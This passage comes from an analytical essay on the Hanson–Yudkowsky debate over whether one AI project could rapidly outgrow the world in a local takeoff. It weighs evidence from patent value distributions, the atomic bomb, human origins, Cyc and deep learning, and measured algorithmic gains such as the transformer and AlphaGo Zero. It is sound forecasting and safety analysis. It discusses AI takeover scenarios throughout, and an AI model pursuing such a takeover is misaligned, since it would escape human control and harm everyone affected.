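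The same inequality appears in newer industries. *New Economic Forces Behind the Value Distribution of Innovation* examines what firms invented to make use of the web and mobile phones, and measures the success of those inventions in 2013. Incremental inventions were spread across many regions, industries and firms. Novel ones rarely succeeded, but the few that did produced the largest gains.

Taken alone, these findings contradict Hanson's claim that most value lies in many small innovations. But patent data leave out most of what Enos and Hollander measured, since companies rarely patent a better way of running a furnace. Even adding all such improvements wouldn't show that innovations are similar in size.

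### What a heavy tail means

Economists describe distributions like these as heavy-tailed, which means that rare, very large values make up much of the total. The simplest example is the Pareto distribution. If the smallest innovation has size 1, the fraction of innovations larger than x is

x^(−a)

where the exponent a determines how quickly large innovations become rare. At a = 1.5, innovations above size 100 are about 32 times rarer than those above size 10. At a = 3, they are 1,000 times rarer. When a is greater than 1, the largest fraction p of innovations holds a share of the total value equal to

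p^(1 − 1/a)

The table applies this to the top 1%. It also gives the share held by innovations less than ten times the size of the smallest, which is one way to define "many small innovations".

| Exponent a | Share held by the top 1% | Share held by innovations under ten times the smallest |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5% | 99% |
| 1.5 | 22% | 68% |
| 1.1 | 66% | 21% |

By this definition, Hanson is right if a is above about 1.3 and wrong otherwise. The figures also depend on the size of the smallest change counted as an innovation, which would be smaller for somebody who counted even tiny adjustments.

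When a = 1, innovations in each tenfold range of size are ten times rarer than those in the range below but ten times more valuable, so every range contributes equally to the total value. When a is below 1, the larger ranges contribute more, and the distribution has no finite average. The average keeps rising as we collect more innovations, because eventually one arrives that is large enough to outweigh the earlier ones.

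Scherer and colleagues estimated exponents below 1 for the most valuable innovations in nearly all their data sets. The exponent was 0.87 for German patents and between 0.61 and 0.65 for university royalties. Only the two sets of new drugs had exponents above 1, at 1.22 and 1.36. The formula for the share of the top 1% doesn't work for exponents below 1, so it can't be used with most of these estimates.

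A Pareto distribution may exaggerate how common the very largest innovations are. *Exploring the Tail of Patented Invention Value Distributions* (Harhoff, Scherer and Vopel, 1997) compared several distributions with patent values, and a log-normal seemed to fit better than a Pareto. A log-normal distribution can be extremely unequal, but its largest values eventually become rare enough for the average to be finite. The two are hard to tell apart in a few hundred patents, but they give very different odds of an innovation a thousand times larger than any in the sample.

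### Whether luck averages out

Hanson argued that luck tends to even out when success depends on thousands of small choices. This argument works when the gains are similar in size and add together, but much less well when they are heavy-tailed. Scherer and Harhoff concluded that even someone who supports many projects still faces substantial uncertainty about the total return.

Small gains can also produce large differences if they compound. Scherer and colleagues followed 110 American technology companies that first sold shares to the public between 1983 and 1986. By the end of 1995, investing $1,000 in each would have returned only slightly more than the Nasdaq index. But the $1,000 in the software company Adobe would have become about $78,000, while many other companies failed. Share prices moved roughly at random from month to month, and the differences between companies grew over time.

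Suppose 100 companies start with the same value, and each one's value rises or falls at random by about 10% every month. After 100 months, the luckiest will typically be worth about 12 times as much as the median company, although none has had a single large success. Random changes that multiply in this way produce a log-normal distribution, the same shape that fitted the patents.

Unequal outcomes therefore don't prove that individual innovations were large, because a lucky competitor can build a considerable lead from small ones. But the lead in this example is 12 times, far less than the roughly millionfold gain that a tiny project would need relative to the rest of the world. The example also allows no copying, which would shrink the lead.

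Random growth probably doesn't explain all the inequality. Scherer and colleagues tested a simple model in which every project had the same potential profit and faced ordinary risks of technical and commercial failure. The top tenth earned only 24% of the profits, far less than in any of the real data. Their more detailed models fitted better when the potential profits were very unequal, which suggests that some opportunities are much larger than others.

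### How both findings can be right

The four continuous oil-refining processes of the early 1920s had nearly identical costs, according to Enos, but their owners earned very different returns. Standard Oil of New Jersey gained roughly $300 million from Tube and Tank, before subtracting the cost of its plants. The much smaller firm that licensed the Cross process gained $4.5 million. Enos called his estimates of returns very crude, but that alone can't explain a difference of almost 70-fold. A large oil company could use an invention in many more refineries than a small firm could.

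Patent values can be much more unequal than the technical advances behind them, because they also depend on the size of the owner's business and the strength of its legal position. Standard Oil of Indiana spent about $200,000 developing the Burton process and gained around $100 million from it, before subtracting the cost of plants. It had strong patents and did not license them widely.

It is also hard to divide the credit between an invention and its improvements. Suppose a process saves $10 million a year when it first enters use and $80 million a year after engineers have improved it. Factory studies compare the improved process with the original, which credits the improvements with $70 million. The owner of a basic patent is paid according to something closer to a comparison with a world without the invention, which credits the invention with all $80 million, since there would have been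 nothing to improve. Neither comparison is wrong, but together they assign $150 million of credit for $80 million of savings.

The advantage a project can keep for itself matters most for a local takeoff, since shared gains do little to put it ahead. Patent values come closer to measuring this private advantage than industry-wide cost savings do, and they are also less favourable to Hanson's premise. His claim that most value usually comes from small innovations is therefore too strong.

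### The largest innovation

A takeoff would need only one extraordinary innovation, so it could still be possible even if the typical innovation is tiny. It depends on how large the largest innovation is compared with the whole economy.

If innovation sizes follow a Pareto distribution, the largest innovation's share of total value depends strongly on the tail exponent, a, with a lower a meaning a heavier tail. Among a million innovations, the largest will typically be about 1,000,000^(1/a) times the size of the smallest. That gives it less than 0.01% of the total value at a = 3, about 0.3% at a = 1.5, and almost 3% at a = 1.1. The chance that it will be at least ten times its typical size is about 0.1% at a = 3, 3% at a = 1.5, and 8% at a = 1.1. When a is below 1, the largest innovation can account for a substantial share of the total no matter how many others there are.

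There have been too few very large innovations to determine the exponent for them with much confidence. The size of past innovations therefore can't by itself justify a probability below 1% for a local takeoff. That estimate also depends on the claims that an innovation that caused one would have to be broad and that others would soon copy it.

The known private gains from innovations are small compared with the whole economy. One patent in the German sample was worth around a billion marks, an extreme value even among these patents. West Germany's annual output was more than a trillion marks by the late 1970s, so the patent's value over its whole life was less than 0.1% of one year's output. Society probably gained more than the owner did. Kline and Rosenberg cite a study of 17 innovations by Mansfield and colleagues that put the median return at 56% a year for society and 25% for the innovating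 firm. Even if we tripled the patent's value to account for this, it would be less than 0.3% of one year's output.

However, a sample of patents from one year is unlikely to include anything as important as electricity or the steam engine. The sample also measures what innovations earned in an economy growing at the usual pace. An innovation that sped up the search for further innovations could be worth little in its first year and an enormous amount later, and patent values from the 1970s provide almost no evidence about that possibility.

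Large innovations have also tended to take years to reach commercial use. In the cracking industry, Enos found an average of about 11 years between an invention and its first commercial use. For 35 other products and processes, from the spinning jenny to nylon, the average was 13.6 years, though some took only a year and the fluorescent lamp took 79.

During such a delay, other people may have the same idea or find a way around it. Three inventors thought of continuous cracking in 1909, and a fourth process began with an invention in 1915. By 1922 all four were in commercial use. Houdry's catalytic process was a more original advance, and two oil companies shared in the rights to it. The other major companies could have adopted it, but a group led by Standard Oil of New Jersey set out to invent around the patents. Within six years the group had developed the Fluid process, which needed far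 less labour.

These cases support Hanson's view that one firm rarely keeps a large advance to itself for long. They are a poor guide to timing in AI, because an oil company had to build a refinery before it could use a new process, whereas an AI company can install new software on computers it already has.

### Nuclear weapons

The atomic bomb is the hardest modern case for the view that progress comes in small steps. The largest conventional bombs of the Second World War weighed about ten tons. The first nuclear test, in July 1945, released as much energy as roughly 20,000 tons of TNT. A commenter on Hanson's post pointed out that none of the many small improvements leading up to the bomb added any explosive power on its own, because none produced a working weapon. The commenter concluded that combining them took the yield from zero to 22 kilotons in one step.

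In this case, gradual research produced a sudden result. A nuclear chain reaction either sustains itself or dies out, so a design that is nearly good enough does almost nothing. If general intelligence had a similar threshold, a project could make ordinary progress for years, looking no more dangerous than its rivals, and then jump ahead. Counting the small ideas that went into the final system would not predict the jump. The bomb shows that such thresholds exist in nature, but not that intelligence has one.

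How sudden the atomic bomb was also depends on what one measures. The energy released by a single bomb rose more than a thousandfold, but the number of people killed in one attack did not at first rise much. American aircraft had killed around 100,000 people in one night in March 1945 by firebombing Tokyo, a toll comparable to that of the atomic bomb at Hiroshima. The atomic bomb let a single aircraft do what had previously taken several hundred.

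The bomb differs from a local takeoff in other ways too. The project that built it did not start small. It cost about $2 billion, employed more than 100,000 people and had the support of the world's largest economy. The United States then had a monopoly for four years, until the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. In those years the United States did not become more powerful than the rest of the world combined, partly because the bomb did nothing to improve American farms, factories or laboratories. It also did little to help design the next bomb.

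The case is therefore strong evidence that a technology can leap ahead on one important measure, but much weaker evidence that a small group could use such a leap to outgrow everyone else. It also reveals a gap in the economic argument, because a weapon can change who has power without producing any wealth, and neither patent values nor factory costs would show its importance in advance.

### A test by citations

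Yudkowsky cited AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned to play Go without studying human games, as evidence of sudden progress. Hanson replied that one large advance should not much change anyone's estimate of how the sizes of advances are distributed, just as one large earthquake should not much change estimates for earthquakes in general. Two large advances in a row, he said, would be stronger evidence that AI is an exception.

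Hanson then suggested looking at how often researchers cite one another's papers. Larger advances should attract more citations, so a field that progresses in a few big steps should have a more unequal distribution of citations. He quoted a paper in *Science* which reported that most disciplines have nearly the same distribution, roughly log-normal, after one divides each paper's citations by the average for its discipline and year to adjust for some fields citing more than others. Hanson expected recent work in machine learning to fit this distribution too, and he thought there should be enough data to check even if the field had become unusual only in the previous five years.

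The test has merit because Hanson stated his prediction in advance and it could have been wrong. But a finding that machine learning lies on the usual curve would be hard to interpret. Hanson himself raised the main difficulty a few days after publishing the post, which is that researchers might cite papers according to their rank within a field instead of the size of their contribution.

Suppose the three best advances in one field are worth 3, 2 and 1, while those in another are worth 900, 30 and 1. If researchers in both fields give half their citations to the best advance, a third to the next and a sixth to the last, the two fields will have identical citation distributions, even though progress in the second is far more lumpy. Hanson thought it would be surprising if fields differed in this way and wanted clear evidence before accepting it.

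The similarity between fields' citation curves seems less surprising given another passage the economist quoted from the same paper. The more citations a paper already has, the more likely it is to receive another, because researchers find new work through the references in old work. This alone can produce a few very famous papers. The paper's model also allows for each article's age and its particular appeal to other scientists. But if citation habits create most of the inequality, all fields could share one curve whether their progress is smooth or lumpy.

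We would learn more from an unusual result than from a normal one. If citations were distributed much more unequally in machine learning than in other fields, despite the citation habits they share, this would be some evidence that machine learning has unusually large advances. We would still have to rule out simpler causes, such as many newcomers citing the same few introductory papers.

Hanson later suggested that the values and citations of patents might be more directly relevant, and asked whether they vary by subject. In data from Scherer and colleagues, the top tenth of new drugs earned about half the returns, while the top tenth of university patents earned over 90%, which suggests that inequality does vary. Part of the difference comes from counting drugs in one case and patents in the other, since several patents often protect a single drug. A fair comparison would use the same unit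 in each field.

Both tests also have trouble detecting a single extreme innovation, which is the case that matters most. One revolutionary paper among tens of thousands would barely change the shape of a citation curve. If a company made a major advance and kept it secret, as a local takeoff requires, there would be no paper to cite and probably no patent to value.

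## Whether intelligence rests on a few insights or many details

Hanson expects AI to improve by small steps, as he thinks most technologies do, because he believes that a mind consists mostly of accumulated details. Hanson (2008) argued in *Shared AI Wins* that nobody would build a capable AI without giving it a great deal of "content". A day later he defined a system's content as its small, modular features, and its architecture as its most important and least modular ones. In a word processor, for example, the spelling dictionary is content, while the way the program represents a document is architecture.

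Hanson imagined a large community of AI developers who serve real customers, follow common standards and share much of their content. If AIs improve mainly by accumulating content, the industry might grow very quickly, but no single project would get far ahead. If architecture matters more, a project could gain a great deal from a discovery that its rivals lack. He suspected that the whole disagreement was ultimately about how powerful architecture is and how quickly people can find improvements to it.

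Yudkowsky answered that intelligence is mostly architecture, and that architecture is mostly deep insight. His example of a deep insight was the Bayesian network, a diagram of which things influence which others, with rules for updating probabilities as evidence arrives. A program that looks for causes in this way can learn about many subjects. In 2011 he guessed that about ten insights, perhaps only one or two of them important, would take AI from below human level to above it, while Hanson expected useful tools to need thousands of insights.

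They also disagreed about how much those insights would have to improve an AI. Hanson estimated that an AI would have to grow by more than twenty orders of magnitude, or over sixty doublings, to go from unimportance to taking over the world. Yudkowsky thought that some years of work would bring an AI to a critical point, after which a further improvement of between a hundredfold and a millionfold, or 7 to 20 doublings, would give it nanotechnology. If each insight doubled an AI's capability, ten of them would multiply it about a thousandfold, which is within Yudkowsky's range but far below Hanson's estimate.

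Hanson warned that anyone who relies on future insights has to ask how often they occur. Yudkowsky replied that whether compact insights exist is a separate question from how soon a group of a given size could find them. He was right to separate the two, but a local takeoff requires both that such insights exist and that one group could find them soon enough.

### Cyc and the human baby

Hanson's favourite example of content was Cyc, a project the computer scientist Douglas Lenat started in 1984 to write down common-sense knowledge by hand. Its staff enter statements such as "Bob works as an engineer" in a formal language, and a program combines them into chains of proof. Lenat had concluded from an earlier program, Eurisko, that AIs learn slowly because they have so little knowledge. He hoped Cyc would eventually contain enough knowledge to read and learn on its own. Hanson conceded that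 other designs might work better, but expected serious AI projects to import Cyc's knowledge.

Yudkowsky thought Cyc knew almost nothing. He suggested replacing all the English names in an AI with random strings of letters and seeing what it could still do. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, would play exactly as well as before. Cyc might still count and check some simple logic, but he thought it would know nothing about the real world. He wrote that intelligence is about being able to learn many things, not about already knowing them.

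Hanson's idea of content included not only facts but anything that helps an architecture focus its attention well. When Yudkowsky asked whether a human baby gets raw data, Hanson agreed that it does, but said that it also inherits expectations about which patterns deserve attention. Adults, he added, then direct its attention further and tell it things.

This makes Hanson's view more plausible but harder to test, because Yudkowsky counted knowing which patterns to look for as part of architecture. Still, Hanson plainly rejected the idea that feeding raw data into the right mathematical design could produce human-level intelligence, calling it "pure fantasy."

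### The argument from human origins

Yudkowsky's best evidence for the power of architecture was the origin of humans. The ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated some six or seven million years ago, a short time in evolution, and human brains are only three to four times as large as those of chimpanzees. Yet only humans built a technological civilisation. Yudkowsky inferred that fairly small changes to the brain had brought an enormous gain in power, and that most of them changed how the brain works rather than its size.

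He also saw no reason to expect the gains to stop at the human level. He argued that if a smaller change to a chimpanzee had been enough to produce a civilisation, people would be having this debate at that lower level of intelligence, so humans are probably close to the least intelligent creatures that could have built one. He pointed to obvious flaws in human thinking, and guessed that scientists would do the mental part of their work at least a thousand times faster if they spent all their time on the key insights. Hanson answered that noticing that a car's bumper is too heavy doesn't mean you know how to make a car.

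Hanson instead credited human success to a crucial change that let people pass on what they had learned, so that each generation could add to it. *A conversation with Professor Robin Hanson, April 20, 2016* (2016), a set of notes by the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, connects this view with the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's book *The Secret of Our Success*. Henrich argues that cultural evolution did more to make humans dominant than the small genetic differences between them and other primates. Once people could store enough knowledge and behaviour in their culture, they advanced much faster than any other species.

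In 2011 Hanson imagined giving a few humans a better brain design and leaving them alone in a forest. He expected the rest of humanity to outcompete them because it had accumulated so much more.

The timing of human history supports him. People with brains much like ours lived for well over 100,000 years before anybody farmed, so civilisation needed culture as well as a good brain. But culture isn't enough by itself, since a chimpanzee raised in a human home doesn't learn engineering.

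The cultural explanation also supports Yudkowsky more than it may seem to. If a small genetic change let humans start accumulating knowledge, that change was an extremely lumpy innovation, and other species could not copy it. Hanson answers that this change can't happen twice. He pointed out to Open Philanthropy that computers have long been able to share knowledge easily. The first AI that learns as well as a person could absorb human culture quickly, but rivals with similar systems could too.

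### One mind against a civilisation

If accumulated knowledge matters so much, a single AI project has to compete with what billions of people know and keep discovering. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky argued that this is less daunting than it sounds. He first roughly estimated humanity's total computing power at nearly 10^26 operations a second, based on seven billion brains, each with 100 trillion connections working about 100 times a second.

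Very little of that power goes into any one scientific problem. Most people aren't scientists, and those who are spend years learning what others already know. They communicate slowly and can't copy skills from one brain to another. Given these limits, Yudkowsky suspected that a moderately well-funded project could buy as much useful computing power as civilisation applies to the relevant problems.

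Yudkowsky illustrated the weakness of large groups with a 1999 internet chess game between the world champion Garry Kasparov and a team called "The World". More than 50,000 people took part at least once, and about 5,000 voted on a typical move. The team played much better than even its best individual players could have, but Kasparov won after 62 moves. Yudkowsky later learned that Kasparov had been reading the team's online discussions, and admitted that this substantially weakened the evidence.

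Chess is also an unusually hard test for a crowd, because everyone works on the same move. In most industries people can specialise, which lets them make things like airliners that no one person, however brilliant, could design and build alone.

The ease of copying is a better reason to expect AI to outperform human groups. A company can copy a trained AI in minutes, while each new human expert takes decades to train. But any company with a trained AI can copy it, so copying alone doesn't put one project ahead of another.

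### What deep learning did to both views

Deep learning trains large networks of simple, adjustable units on many examples. Its success weakened the case for Cyc, because the leading AI systems do not need Cyc's hand-built database. Economist Writing Every Day's *Learning the Bitter Lesson at EconLog* (2026) summarises a well-known explanation by the computer scientist Richard Sutton. AI researchers have repeatedly assumed that the next advance would depend on specialised human expertise, but methods that use more computation have done better than those that rely on such expertise. In chess, for example, brute-force search on special hardware defeated programs that relied on human knowledge of the game. Feeding data into a fairly simple mathematical design worked far better than Hanson had thought possible.

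Yudkowsky had a different design in mind, however, and in 2008 he was emphatic that he was not using neural networks. He criticised the plan to buy a supercomputer as powerful as the brain and run the best available neural network on it, because he thought people should understand intelligence before trying to build it. He also guessed that a mind about as smart as a human could run on a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even 1996. Developers instead made progress by using far more computing power than that, without understanding much of what goes on inside their networks.

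Language models also needed a great deal of human content, because they first learn to predict the next word in a large share of what people have written. Hanson had said that an AI would have to inherit "big chunks of the vast human content heritage". Language models do, although they learn from books and websites rather than from statements that Lenat's staff typed in.

Open Philanthropy had suggested a way for both men to be partly right. Its staff thought a few insights were unlikely to make an AI good at many tasks directly, but might let it learn very quickly to do them well. The resulting AI might be complicated even though a few learning methods had produced it. Language models fit this description fairly well. Programmers can write the basic learning procedure in a short program, but the trained model may contain hundreds of billions of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

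The table compares the two men's main expectations with the record so far.

| Question | Hanson | Yudkowsky | Record by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is Cyc's hand-built knowledge useful? | Promising | Almost worthless | Favours Yudkowsky |
| Will brain emulation arrive before other AI? | Somewhat more likely than not | Probably not | Favours Yudkowsky |
| Will AI designs converge on a standard? | Yes | Variety will remain a barrier | Favours Hanson |
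| Will an improvement to one AI help others? | Yes | Mostly not | Favours Hanson |
| How much computing power does AI need? | A great deal | Perhaps only a desktop computer | Favours Hanson |
| Does AI need human content? | Yes, a great deal | Much less | Hanson for language, Yudkowsky for Go |
| How many insights does AI need? | Thousands, mostly small | About ten | Unclear |

Hanson is slightly ahead by number of rows, but some rows matter much more than others, and several are open to dispute. The convergence of AI designs is one of the clearer ones. In *Shared AI Wins*, Hanson argued that new technologies usually begin in many styles and then settle on a few. Most leading AI systems now use the transformer, a type of neural network that Google researchers published in 2017. A better transformer can help with speech and images as well as text.

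Yudkowsky was closer to the truth about sharing what AIs have learned. He had written that if two AIs separately formed concepts of an apple, their thoughts would effectively be in different languages. Developers can sometimes combine two models by averaging their parameters, but this usually works only when both began as copies of the same partly trained model. Developers can't easily move a single fact between language models that trained separately. But they can train one model on another's answers, which passes on many skills without having to match the models' internal workings.

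The evidence on whether AI needs human content varies by task. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), whose authors include Yudkowsky, points out that Go programs took only about a year to go from never beating even the weakest professionals to never losing to the strongest. AlphaGo Zero surpassed centuries of human Go knowledge in three days. But Go has exact rules, and a program can play itself millions of times and get a clear result each time. For StarCraft II, a video game more complicated than Go, DeepMind first trained its program on human games. Chess programs took much longer than Go programs to pass through the human range. They played at an amateur level in the 1960s and did not defeat the world champion in a match until 1997.

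In mathematics and programming, as in Go, a computer can often check the answer. 80,000 Hours' *what the hell happened with agi timelines* recounts that many people in the industry had hoped training on such tasks would also make models better at messier ones. That hope faded, which helps explain why forecasts for the arrival of advanced AI moved later during 2025, before moving earlier again.

The number of insights is the hardest row to score because nobody has agreed on what counts as one. One way to compare ideas with hardware is to ask whether researchers in 2008 would have gained more from the main papers behind today's language models or from a warehouse full of today's chips. If the papers would have helped more, ideas were the main thing missing, as Yudkowsky thought; otherwise, Hanson was right to give hardware most of the credit. Experts disagree about the answer, partly because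 researchers with enough chips might soon have found many of the ideas by experiment.

Deep learning weakens Hanson's argument against a local takeoff that improving one of a mind's many specialised parts does little for the whole. In his 2016 conversation with Open Philanthropy, he compared such an improvement to Google's advances in software, which gave the company a large advantage in its own industry but a small one relative to the world economy. A better learning method, however, can improve everything the system learns. Hanson counted such breadth among the three rare traits that a takeoff would need, and it now looks less rare, at least within AI. But the shared design that makes an improvement broad also makes it easier for rivals to use once they know about it.

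Hanson hasn't changed his mind about the broader pattern. In 2011 he acknowledged that Cyc might have too little content, or the wrong kind, but he credited most recent successes in AI to cheaper hardware and to combining many small contributions. In the 2023 essay that *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes, he still argued that the world economy grows fairly steadily because innovations are typically tiny compared with it. The success of a general learning method doesn't refute this, since a simple, broad method can add little to world output at first.

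### One system or many services

Drexler's picture of AI as a collection of services concerns the lumpiness of tasks, not of innovations. His report, *Reframing Superintelligence*, separates performing a task from learning to perform it. A translation service only translates, while other services develop better translators, test them and monitor them in use. The collection can improve rapidly without any one service improving itself. Each service also has a narrow task, which gives it little reason to take over the world.

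*How Lumpy AI Services?* quotes several critics who doubted that such a collection could compete with a single system. Shah thought deep learning had already shown in computer vision and language that training one system to do a whole task works better than assembling one from human-designed parts. Other objections were that many complex tasks don't divide neatly, and that services needing similar abilities would be more efficient if they merged.

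Drexler wanted people to divide a broad goal into narrower ones and check that each was safe. Peter McCluskey, another reader of Drexler's report, thought that if the goal was to cure cancer, these checks might delay a cure by hours or by months, and he found it unsettling that people might be tempted to use a single agent instead. Hanson replied that even the best machine-learning systems had a lot of internal structure, and that systems with a much wider scope would need more.

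The critics were right that general systems would replace many narrow ones. Drexler's examples of AI services included translation, image recognition and speech recognition, and one general-purpose model can now do all three. But the way companies often use AI for large jobs looks much more like Drexler's picture. They divide the work among several agents, some of which plan while others write code or check the results.

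The resemblance is only partial because the agents in a team are often copies of the same model, so they may share the same flaws and a single company may control them all. Dividing work among agents doesn't spread power as buying services from separate firms would.

### A method that nobody has found yet

The debate about deep insights could reopen if language models aren't the most powerful kind of AI. Language models still depend on a lot of detailed work. *Large Language Models Are General — But Not That General*, a letter from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes improving what these models know as more piecemeal than most people realise. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers for his podcast, points out in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that many companies now specialise in building practice environments that teach models to use a web browser or build financial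 models in Excel. Patel argues that most of this work would be pointless if AIs were about to learn on the job as people do.

This effort fits Hanson's picture of AI as an accumulation of many skills. It could also mean that current models lack an important ability that would make the effort unnecessary. Patel (2026) argues in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* that they still lack basic learning abilities, which makes them less productive, though he expects superintelligence by 2030.

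A minority of AI safety researchers expect the missing ability to come from a new and fairly simple method, and they still think a local takeoff is likely. Their main evidence is the human brain. Its cortex, the folded outer layer, has a broadly similar structure throughout, and they regard it as essentially one general learning method. The design must also be fairly compact, because it shares a genome of about 20,000 genes with the rest of the body. Yet people with this one design have invented farming, computers and rockets, although it didn't evolve for any of them.

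On this view, language models became useful early because they could imitate human writing. A more brain-like AI would have to work things out for itself, so it might look unimpressive until it was nearly as capable as a person. It could then pass human level with little further work, much as AlphaGo Zero did in Go.

In the boldest version of this forecast, such an AI could learn everything it needed on a single gaming graphics chip. Getting from its first impressive results to superintelligence would take at most 30 person-years of research and at most about two years. The AI would not have to improve itself for this to happen, because human researchers would already have done most of the work.

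The brain shows that a very general learning method is possible, but not that the first working version would need little computing power. Early versions of a new method are usually inefficient, so developers with large data centres could probably get useful results from them long before anyone could run an efficient version on one chip. These developers might also combine the new method with language models, which would make its arrival more gradual.

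A simple method may still take a long time to find. A short guide could explain the core of a modern language model, yet the field took many years to develop such a model. Evolution had to build the brain through changes that were mostly useful at the time, which suggests that partial versions can work. But AI researchers may not find the pieces in such a convenient order. If they find an essential piece last, the system might suddenly start working, as the atomic bomb did.

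If a method needed so little computing power, tens of thousands of groups around the world might be able to train such a system once they knew its details. Many rivals would have time to join in if superintelligence came two years after the first impressive results, but not if it came within a week.

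## How large the main advances in deep learning were

Measuring the size of each advance in AI is easier than counting the insights behind it. Researchers measure it by estimating how much extra compute (the computing power used to train a model) the old method would have needed to get the same result.

### Measuring advances in computation

If a new method matches an old one with a tenth of the compute, its compute-equivalent gain is 10. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, compared programs that translate English into French. A transformer from 2017 matched a network from 2014 with 61 times less compute, a gain of nearly six doublings. A developer with the older design would have needed 61 times as many chips, or 61 times as long, to get the same result. The figure covers everything that changed between the two programs, so the transformer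 design accounts for only part of the gain.

Because gains multiply, researchers usually compare them on a logarithmic scale. On that scale, a tenfold improvement accounts for half of a hundredfold total gain.

The measured rate of progress can depend heavily on the accuracy target. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) found that the compute needed to recognise images with 60% accuracy halved every 7.7 months, while the compute needed for 88% accuracy halved about every three weeks. Probably only a few recent models had reached the higher target, so a couple of good results could make progress look extremely fast.

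### A few large gains and many small ones

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated the pace of progress from 231 language models published between 2012 and 2023. They started from a formula for a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next piece of text:

loss = A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training text, and the other letters are constants. Ho and colleagues treated better methods as a steady yearly increase in N and D. They estimated that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Extending this trend from 2014 to 2023 gives a total gain of about 22,000-fold, although they observed no gain as large as 10,000-fold in their data.

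This study can't show whether progress was lumpy, because its formula assumes a constant rate of improvement. When Ho and colleagues tested for a change of pace, they found a pronounced difference only if they split the data at the start of 2017, the year the transformer was introduced. They estimated the gain from the transformer at a factor of 7.2, with a range of 3.3 to 45.7. On a logarithmic scale, that is about a fifth of the total gain, or nearly two years of average progress.

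In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small language models, changing one component at a time, and measured how much compute each version needed. Most of the improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Their effects also overlapped, so all the tested changes together, including the transformer, reduced it by a factor of 7.9, less than the 21.7 predicted by multiplying the separate gains.

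Two changes mattered much more in large models than in small ones. One was the switch to the transformer from the LSTM, an older network that reads text one piece at a time. The other was Chinchilla scaling, a better rule for dividing compute between a bigger model and more training text. Extrapolating to 2023 training budgets, Gundlach and colleagues estimated that the transformer contributed a factor of 352, Chinchilla scaling 3.7, and everything else 2.6. Together these multiply to about 3,360, and the two large changes account for 88% of that on a logarithmic scale.

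The transformer was not worth 352 when Google researchers published it. Its gain was about 8 in the easiest comparison and about 77 at the budgets of 2017, because transformers make better use of extra compute than LSTMs do. Suppose the avoidable part of the loss falls in proportion to C^(−α) with the old method and C^(−β) with the new one, where C is compute. The gain is then proportional to

C^(1 − α/β)

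which keeps growing with C as long as β is larger than α. A single invention can therefore look like years of steady progress. In the extrapolation by Gundlach and colleagues, the advantage of modern transformers over the LSTM grows by about 63% a year simply because developers keep using more compute. Measured against an ordinary transformer, the same models show no growth at all.

These figures are uncertain because the largest model in the experiments had only 29 million parameters, and a small error in the exponents would greatly change the result for 2023. They also leave out gains from better training data. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) combined published methods and data sets from different years between 2019 and 2025, and found that better data gave a 12-fold gain and better methods only a 3.7-fold gain. If we multiply the total of 3,360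 by 12 to include data, the share of the two large changes falls from 88% to about 68%. This estimate is rough because the two studies cover different years and measure performance differently.

| Advance | Compute-equivalent gain | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, compared with older designs | 7.2 (3.3 to 45.7) | Ho and colleagues, statistical estimate |
| Transformer, compared with the LSTM | About 77 at 2017 budgets, 352 at 2023 budgets | Gundlach and colleagues, extrapolation |
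| Chinchilla scaling | 3.7 at 2023 budgets | Gundlach and colleagues, calculation |
| Other changes combined | 2.6 | Gundlach and colleagues, experiments and earlier estimates |
| Better data, 2019 to 2025 | 12 | Patel and Han, experiments on small models |
| Better published methods, 2019 to 2025 | 3.7 | Patel and Han, experiments on small models |

Nearly all the changes were small, but a few large ones provided most of the measured gain. This pattern resembles the heavy tail in patent values more than Hanson's picture of many small innovations. Training data fits his picture better, because developers improve it mainly by collecting text more widely and filtering it more carefully.

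But the large gains would have done little for a small project. Gundlach and colleagues estimated that somebody training a model with 10^16 operations would have gained only about 20-fold from all the progress since 2012. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) argues that a future leap in algorithms can't deliver an arbitrarily large leap in capability until the developer has enough compute to use it. A small project may also fail to recognise a valuable idea. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an invented example in which a change saves about a tenth of the compute in a small test but three quarters of it in a run 100,000 times larger.

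The compute used for notable models grew about fourfold a year, so even a 352-fold gain equals only about four years of that growth.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined 1,324 test scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single scale of capability, and estimated that algorithmic efficiency improved about sixfold a year, compared with less than threefold in the 2024 study. Part of the difference is probably that benchmark scores also reflect improvements made after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. A sixfold gain could come from one large change or twenty changes of 9.4% each, so the yearly rate doesn't show how lumpy progress was. But the capability of the best models rose in a roughly straight line, by 0.55 units a year on the combined scale.

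### AlphaGo Zero

One project could still make a sudden jump while the field as a whole improved smoothly. Yudkowsky thought he had seen such a jump in 2017, when Google's AI company DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero. The program had improved without redesigning itself, so he concluded that an AI could make sudden gains without self-improvement. He also saw the program as strong evidence against the view that AI must progress slowly because it has to duplicate the work of human civilisation.

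Hanson replied that one outlier is weak evidence about a distribution, though two in a row would be stronger. Whether he was right depends on what one expected beforehand. Suppose AI research has produced 1,000 advances whose sizes follow a Pareto distribution. The table gives the chance that at least one of them is more than 100 times the size of the smallest, and the chance that at least two are.

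| Tail exponent a | At least one such advance | At least two |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.1% | Almost zero |
| 1.5 | 63% | 26% |
| 1.1 | 99.8% | 99% |

A single giant advance would nearly rule out an exponent of 3, so it should greatly change the mind of anyone who thought all advances were small. But it would hardly help to choose between 1.5 and 1.1, though a second giant advance would favour 1.1 by almost four to one. Hanson already accepted that big innovations sometimes happen, so his reply was reasonable given his views.

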